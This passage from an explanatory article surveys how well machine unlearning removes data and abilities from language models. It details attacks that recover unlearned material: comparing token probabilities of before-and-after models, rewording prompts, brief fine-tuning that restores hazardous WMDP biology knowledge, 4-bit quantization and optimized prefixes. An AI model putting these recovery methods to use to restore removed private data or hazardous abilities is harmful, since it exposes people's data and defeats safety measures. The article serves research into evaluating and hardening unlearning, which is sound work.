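Passing U-LiRA does not prove that a model has unlearned the data either, because U-LiRA, like LiRA, fits bell curves to models' outputs, and these curves may fit badly after unlearning. In a constructed example where the unlearned models' outputs formed two clusters, U-LiRA was right 58% of the time, while a version without bell curves was right nearly 80% of the time.

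### Whose data the average hides

An average can also hide the people most at risk. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on emails from the energy company Enron, many of which contain phone numbers. Houston's area code, 713, appears 135,307 times in the full collection, while Allentown's, 484, appears once. An evaluator who picks a forget set at random will almost never include the rare codes.

They compared three forget sets, each 1% of the training data. One was random. The second contained the same emails with every area code replaced by the rarest one, so that any difference had to come from the code. The third contained real emails with the rarest codes. These are the PrivLeak scores for a test based on loss:

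| Method | GPT-2, random | GPT-2, swapped code | GPT-2, rare codes | Llama 2 7B, random | Llama 2 7B, swapped code | Llama 2 7B, rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 | 0.060 | 0.242 | 0.172 |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 | 0.059 | 0.162 | 0.170 |
| Langevin | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 | 0.033 | 0.180 | 0.104 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 | −0.562 | −0.430 | −0.464 |

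In most combinations of model, method and test, the rare data leaked at least 20% more than the random data. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 was an exception, as it overshot badly on all three sets and worst on the random one. Much of the gap existed before unlearning (first row), because the models had memorized the unusual emails more strongly. The methods therefore left the owners of rare data more exposed, but not necessarily because they were worse at removing it.

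The Llama 2 scores also show that a value near zero is not enough to establish that unlearning worked. On random emails, the model scored 0.059 after unlearning with SCRUB and 0.060 with no unlearning.

Unlearning may even harm the privacy of people who never asked for their data to be removed. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, membership became easier to infer for more than half of the retained examples after SCRUB and after the sparsity method. The share was nearly 70% for a method that combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set. Hayes and colleagues think this happens because many methods train further on the retained data, which strengthens the model's memorization of it.

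### What two versions of a model reveal

A tester who also has the model from before unlearning can see what changed. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) used this comparison to sort examples into unseen, forgotten and retained. Their attack uses the probability that each version of the model assigns to an example's correct label. This probability tends to be high in both versions for retained examples, low in both for unseen ones, and lower after unlearning for forgotten ones. The attacker trains a small classifier on pairs of these probabilities from the attacker's own models.

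Fu and colleagues tried this on Pythia-70m, a small language model that they had fine-tuned to label sentences by sentiment. After they removed 2% of the sentences, the attack sorted 73.7% of examples correctly after retraining, 70.6% after NPO and 68.5% after gradient ascent, compared with 33% for guessing. Retraining thus offered no protection against an attacker with both versions of the model. It made the forgotten sentences easier to pick out than the approximate methods did, probably because it changed the model's predictions on them more. However, the conditions favoured the attacker, because the fine-tuned model labelled 99% of its training sentences correctly but only 46% of new ones, and such a large gap makes membership easy to detect.

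They also found more leakage from retained data, including after full retraining. On one image dataset, an existing attack recognised 76.0% of retained pictures as members before unlearning and 82.6% afterwards. Those percentages don't account for false alarms, so by themselves they don't show that the attack got better at telling members from non-members.

An attacker with both versions can go beyond membership and recover the removed text. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, combine the two models' predictions one token at a time. Let $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ be the probabilities that the earlier and later models give a candidate token. The attack scores each candidate by

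$$\log p_{\text{after}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}),$$

where the guidance weight $w$ controls how strongly the attack exaggerates the change. With $w = 2$, choosing the highest score is the same as choosing the highest value of $p_{\text{before}}^2 / p_{\text{after}}$.

Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of the next word in the woman's post from 0.30 to 0.10 and raises the probability of a rival word from 0.40 to 0.50. Either model alone would choose the rival. But the drop caused by unlearning gives the removed word a score of $0.30^2/0.10 = 0.90$, while the rival scores $0.40^2/0.50 = 0.32$, so the attack picks the right word.

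The division could also favour implausible words. A word whose probability fell from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-15}$ would score 10, higher than both. The attack therefore considers only words whose probability under the earlier model was at least a hundred-thousandth that of the most likely word.

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on news articles from MUSE. With Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, an attacker could recover 0.4% of the removed passages exactly from the later model alone, 10.1% from the earlier model alone and 22.4% from both. With Llama 2 7B, the figures were 1.3%, 38.4% and 43.8%. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on 1,000 fictitious patient records they had generated. An attacker could recover none of the removed records exactly from the later model, 14% from the earlier one and 21% from both. Much of the danger comes from the earlier model, which already leaked before any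 unlearning, and comparing the two models increases it.

This doesn't contradict the game or the $(\epsilon,\delta)$ guarantee, since both concern an attacker who sees only the later model. The attack also requires the token probabilities of both versions, either from downloaded models or from saved responses of a service that reveals them. For the news articles, the attacker also had to know the first half of each passage. "Exact" unlearning here means that the developer repeated the fine-tuning from the pretrained model without the forget set. Nobody repeated the pretraining, so the results do not show how much an attacker could recover if the removed text had been one page among billions in the pretraining data.

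The defences Wu and colleagues tried were disappointing. Adding unrelated text to the retraining data, up to ten times as much as the developer had removed, only slightly reduced recovery. Random noise in the training updates worked better, but enough noise to cancel the attack's advantage left the model barely more useful on the retained data than it had been before fine-tuning. A company that offers its model only as a service can withdraw the old version and stop revealing token probabilities, but one that has published the parameters can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

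## Can unlearned material be brought back?

Unlearned material often comes back, although some of the tests that show this may themselves give the model the answers. Researchers call unlearning "shallow" for three reasons. The model may still give the answer when asked in a different way, which anyone with chat access can try. It may give the answer again after a little more training, which requires access to the model's parameters or a fine-tuning service. The material may also return when the parameters are stored at lower precision. People routinely do this to save memory, so they may bring the material back by accident.

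### Asking in a different way

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording a question brings back an unlearned answer. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on all of TOFU's invented authors and then made it unlearn two of them. They compared four unlearning methods: NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a simpler version of NPO) and AltPO, which also trains the model to prefer plausible alternative answers. For each of the 40 questions about the two authors, a second language model wrote prompts in eight styles, such as role-play, appeals to authority and multiple choice, and revised the ones that failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

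| Method | Forget quality | PrivLeak (%) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 29.43 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 4.28 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | −5.41 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | −29.93 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |

SimNPO scored almost perfectly on both standard measures, yet three quarters of the attacks on it succeeded. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a summary for Microsoft Research, describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

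Plain questions translated into seven other languages drew out unlearned material only 2.95% of the time. However, Gupta and colleagues measured those leaks by word overlap with a reference answer, which can miss a correct answer worded differently, and they warn against comparing the two rates directly.

The attack rates are also hard to interpret because the paper gives no rate for a model that never trained on the two authors. Its main example is that the SimNPO model correctly gave Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace as Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from his surname. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, tested a retrained model of this kind on the same 40 questions. It scored 0.409 on ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with the reference. The scores from Gupta and colleagues' judge correlated closely with ROUGE-L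 (0.924). A model that never trained on the two authors might therefore often pass the 0.2 threshold just by answering in the expected form.

A human who checked ten responses also found errors in the judge's scores, agreeing with it on seven. For a question about what Al-Kuwaiti's parents did for a living, the reference answer was a florist and a game developer. The model answered an architect and a journalist, yet the judge scored this 0.739. The judge gave only 0.190 to another response that revealed the right answer. The researchers chose the ten responses to cover different methods and attacks, so the three errors can't be used to estimate the judge's error rate.

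Some of the recovered answers are hard to explain as guesses. When asked how the professions of another author's parents had influenced his writing, the NPO model reproduced the whole reference sentence, including the father's artistic skills and the mother's expertise in sociology, neither of which was in the prompt. Some facts were clearly still recoverable after unlearning, but 74.7% is not a reliable estimate of how many. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter judge and recovered between 8.25% and 60% of TOFU answers, depending on the unlearning method, but the model that wrote its prompts was shown the hidden answers.

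### A little further training

Much of the evidence on further training comes from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions by Li and colleagues on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Unlearning here aims to remove an ability, so membership tests don't apply. Evaluators instead check whether the model can still answer the questions and whether the ability returns.

The best-known result comes from Łucki and colleagues (2024), who tested a model unlearned with RMU. According to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), unlearning reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Further training on just five examples from outside the forget set raised it to 62.4%, restoring about 94% of the lost accuracy.

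Other researchers varied the training data. According to Feng and colleagues, Hu and colleagues found that training on a small, unrelated dataset could make an unlearned model output harmful knowledge again. Deeb and Roger studied whether training on some of the removed facts would bring back related ones. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes a test of this kind, where evaluators retrain the model on 10% or 30% of the forget set and question it only on the rest. A separate version retrains it on 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples to check whether a customer could undo the unlearning by accident.

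The unlearning methods that best resist deliberate relearning may not be the ones that best resist ordinary fine-tuning. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) applied twelve methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on WMDP's biology questions. They then trained each model either for 100 steps on the forget set or for 250 steps on an unrelated task, such as school mathematics or labelling the sentiment of sentences. Training on the forget set brought back more of the unlearned material. Among methods without special protection, NPO and its relatives generally resisted this relearning better than RMU did, but RMU held up better than NPO under unrelated training. A developer who tests only one kind of further training could therefore choose a method that is vulnerable to the other.

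NPO may seem effective partly because it damages the model's ability to write. When Fan and colleagues asked for written answers, 70% of the original model's responses contained the correct answer, compared with 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO. On one question, though, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string. Fan and colleagues suggest that this damage may also make the model less sensitive to adversarial prompts.

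### Lower precision

A 4-bit model stores each parameter as one of 16 values within a given range. Unlearning often changes parameters very little, so rounding can erase the change. For example, if unlearning moves a parameter from 0.41 to 0.44 and the available values are 0.1 apart, both round to 0.4, and the stored parameter is the same as it would have been without unlearning.

Fan and colleagues tested whether quantization brings back unlearned material, using the *Harry Potter* text in MUSE. After unlearning with NPO, the model scored 2.10 out of 100 on questions about the removed text at full precision, 2.12 at 8 bits and 30.30 at 4 bits. Its score on retained material fell from 55.31 to 48.79, so the rise did not come from a general improvement.

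This large increase may not mean that the removed material came back, because a retrained model would not have scored 2 either. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues measured 0.303, or 30.3 out of 100, on the same kind of question for a model retrained without the removed books. That is almost the same as the score after rounding, though the match could be a coincidence because the two groups may have used different starting models. Still, it suggests that NPO had pushed the score far below a retrained model's, and that rounding reversed the excess without necessarily restoring anything the retrained model would lack.

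The effect also depends on the method and the task. RMU's score on the removed text fell from 24.44 to 8.16 at 4 bits, but its score on retained material also fell, from 59.55 to 25.84, so rounding damaged the model as a whole. On WMDP, accuracy stayed at 28% for NPO and fell from 27% to 26% for RMU. A developer who plans to release a 4-bit version needs to test that version, since the full-precision scores may not apply to it.

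### When the test supplies the answer

Feng and colleagues argue that many of these tests can't distinguish recovering knowledge from teaching it. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, ten for each, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 predates TOFU, so it could not have known any of the authors. Yet this training significantly improved its answers to questions about authors it had never seen. The biographies evidently share patterns that help a model guess. If an unlearned model improves in the same way after training on retained authors, the improvement alone doesn't show that it still remembers the forgotten ones.

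They raise a similar objection to optimized prefixes, strings that a computer search finds and places before every question. Łucki and colleagues had used a prefix of 100 tokens, optimized on fewer than ten questions, to bring accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, a prefix of that length can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}.$$

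The answer to a four-option question takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so specifying 55% of the roughly 1,300 answers would take about

$$1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}.$$

The prefix could in principle contain all the answers it appeared to recover.

A prefix can raise a model's score without undoing any unlearning. Feng and colleagues showed this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had not undergone unlearning. They trained a copy on the test questions until it overfitted, then used the copy and seven questions to optimize a prefix. Putting this prefix before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

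This is a serious problem for prefix attacks, but it doesn't prove that the earlier prefix contained the answers. A prefix with room for 1,500 bits doesn't necessarily hold the right ones, and a search that uses fewer than ten questions provides little information about the answers to the others. In the Llama experiment, by contrast, the search used a copy of the model that had already been trained on the whole test. The prefix might also have helped the original model use knowledge it already had.

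The objection is even weaker against the five-example result, because five examples from outside the forget set can hardly teach a model the answers to hundreds of biology questions. Most of the recovered accuracy must have come from knowledge still in the model, and Feng and colleagues treat the result as evidence of relatively weak unlearning.

It is less clear what the model recovered, because a multiple-choice score can depend on how the evaluator reads the answer. A model that can pick the right letter may still be unable to explain the answer to someone who wants to use it. Evaluators can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D or those of the answers' full text. Feng and colleagues found that further training tended to restore the original accuracy when they compared letters but not when they compared full text, particularly after NPO. With an optimized prefix, accuracy was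 53.9% when they looked at letters and 26.3% when they checked the text the model wrote.

Two principles have been proposed for fair tests of unlearning. The first, *minimal information injection*, is that a test should add as little information to the model as possible, and evaluators should state how much an attacker may add. The second, *downstream task awareness*, is that evaluators should test a model in the ways people will use it, including with open-ended questions, and report whether material leaks in each format.

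Extracting a long passage with a much shorter prompt satisfies the first principle almost automatically. If a prompt of 10 tokens makes a model produce a particular passage of 100 unpredictable tokens, the prompt was too short to contain the passage. Feng and colleagues recommend searching for the shortest prompt that produces the passage and treating a high ratio of passage length to prompt length as strong evidence that the model still holds the text. A failed search, like any failed extraction, is inconclusive.

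The natural control for a relearning attack is to give the same further training to a model retrained without the unlearned material. If that model improves as much as the unlearned model, both probably learned the material from the further training. *UNO* (2025) includes this comparison for image generators, but many tests on language models leave it out.

### Methods built to resist recovery

Developers can design unlearning methods to resist such attacks. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, two modified versions of NPO generally resisted both relearning and unrelated training better than NPO did. One searches for parameters where small changes have little effect on forgetting, and the other trains the model to keep its forgetting stable while it learns another task. TAR, a tamper-resistant relative of RMU, was also more resistant, but it made the model markedly worse at following instructions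 and solving mathematics problems. Another variant, which disturbs the model's activations during unlearning, did not consistently improve on RMU.

BLADE, a method by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, makes the model uncertain about each token of the forgotten answers and stops once the model is uncertain enough. It alternates these updates with training on the retain set. On the smaller 1-billion-parameter Llama, with 1% of TOFU's authors removed, two adversarial prompts recovered the answer 2.5% of the time after BLADE and 22.5% after NPO.

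One further pass of training on the forget set, however, lowered BLADE's composite score, which combines forgetting with performance on other material, by 69% on average. But this pass trains the model on the same answers used to test it, so even a model that had never known them would learn some. Without a model retrained without the forget set as a control, the 69% drop can't show how much had survived the unlearning.

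BLADE's resistance to questions also weakens privacy. In the same 1% test, the retrained model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.166, while BLADE gave them 0.002. BLADE sometimes answers questions about forgotten authors with meaningless tokens, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues consider safer than a plausible falsehood. For the woman with the forum post, though, such nonsense would be a sign that the company had removed her data. BLADE's PrivLeak score was 88.4, far from the ideal of zero.

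In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) look for knowledge that never reaches the model's output. The final step of a language model turns its activations into scores for the next token. They prove that a piece of information can have almost no effect on these scores while the activations still carry it. To find such information, they trained a small decoder at each layer on part of the forget set and tested it on the rest. One model unlearned with NPO gave the wrong year for an event in a news article, but a decoder three layers before the end produced the right one.

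Their method, PARS, trains the model against such decoders to minimize what they can extract. After relearning on a small part of the forget set, the PARS model scored 61% lower on reciting the removed news articles than a model unlearned with an earlier relearning-resistant method, but only 19% lower on questions about the facts in those articles.

Two other methods appear more resistant in their papers' own tests. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), relearning on 20% of the forgotten images raised an image-and-text model's accuracy on questions about them only from 29.3% to 30.6%. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes a method that detects unwanted knowledge in a model's activations and intervenes as the model runs. With this method, forgetting changed by less than 1% under repeated sampling, further training and adversarial prompts.

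An intervention at run time works only against people who can't remove it, so it suits a company that keeps its model on its own servers better than one that publishes the parameters. BLADE has a similar weakness, because it stores its changes in a small set of added parameters, and switching those off restores the original model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues present this as a convenient way to correct mistakes, but anyone who has the original model and the added parameters as separate parts still has everything the model was supposed to forget.

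### Filtering the data before training

Removing unwanted material before training avoids the risk that unlearning will leave a hidden copy in the model. If the filter catches every copy of an unguessable private fact, such as a phone number, then rewording prompts, rounding the model's weights or training it on other people's data cannot bring that fact back.

The advantage is less certain for an ability, because an attacker can teach it to the filtered model. It then depends on whether the filtered model takes longer to learn the ability than an unlearned model takes to relearn it. *UNO* offers a small comparison for image generators, in which each model trained for 50 steps on 20 examples of the removed kind of image. All the unlearned models then produced fewer of the removed images than the model retrained without those images when the images were handwritten digits, but more when they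 were faces. Each result came from a single run, and image generators may differ from language models, but a model that has never trained on something evidently isn't always slower to learn it.

Filtering also requires the developer to know in advance what to leave out. A developer can do this for a field such as hazardous biology, but may lose harmless material close to it. The woman asked for removal after the company had trained its model, so filtering could help her only in the next model.
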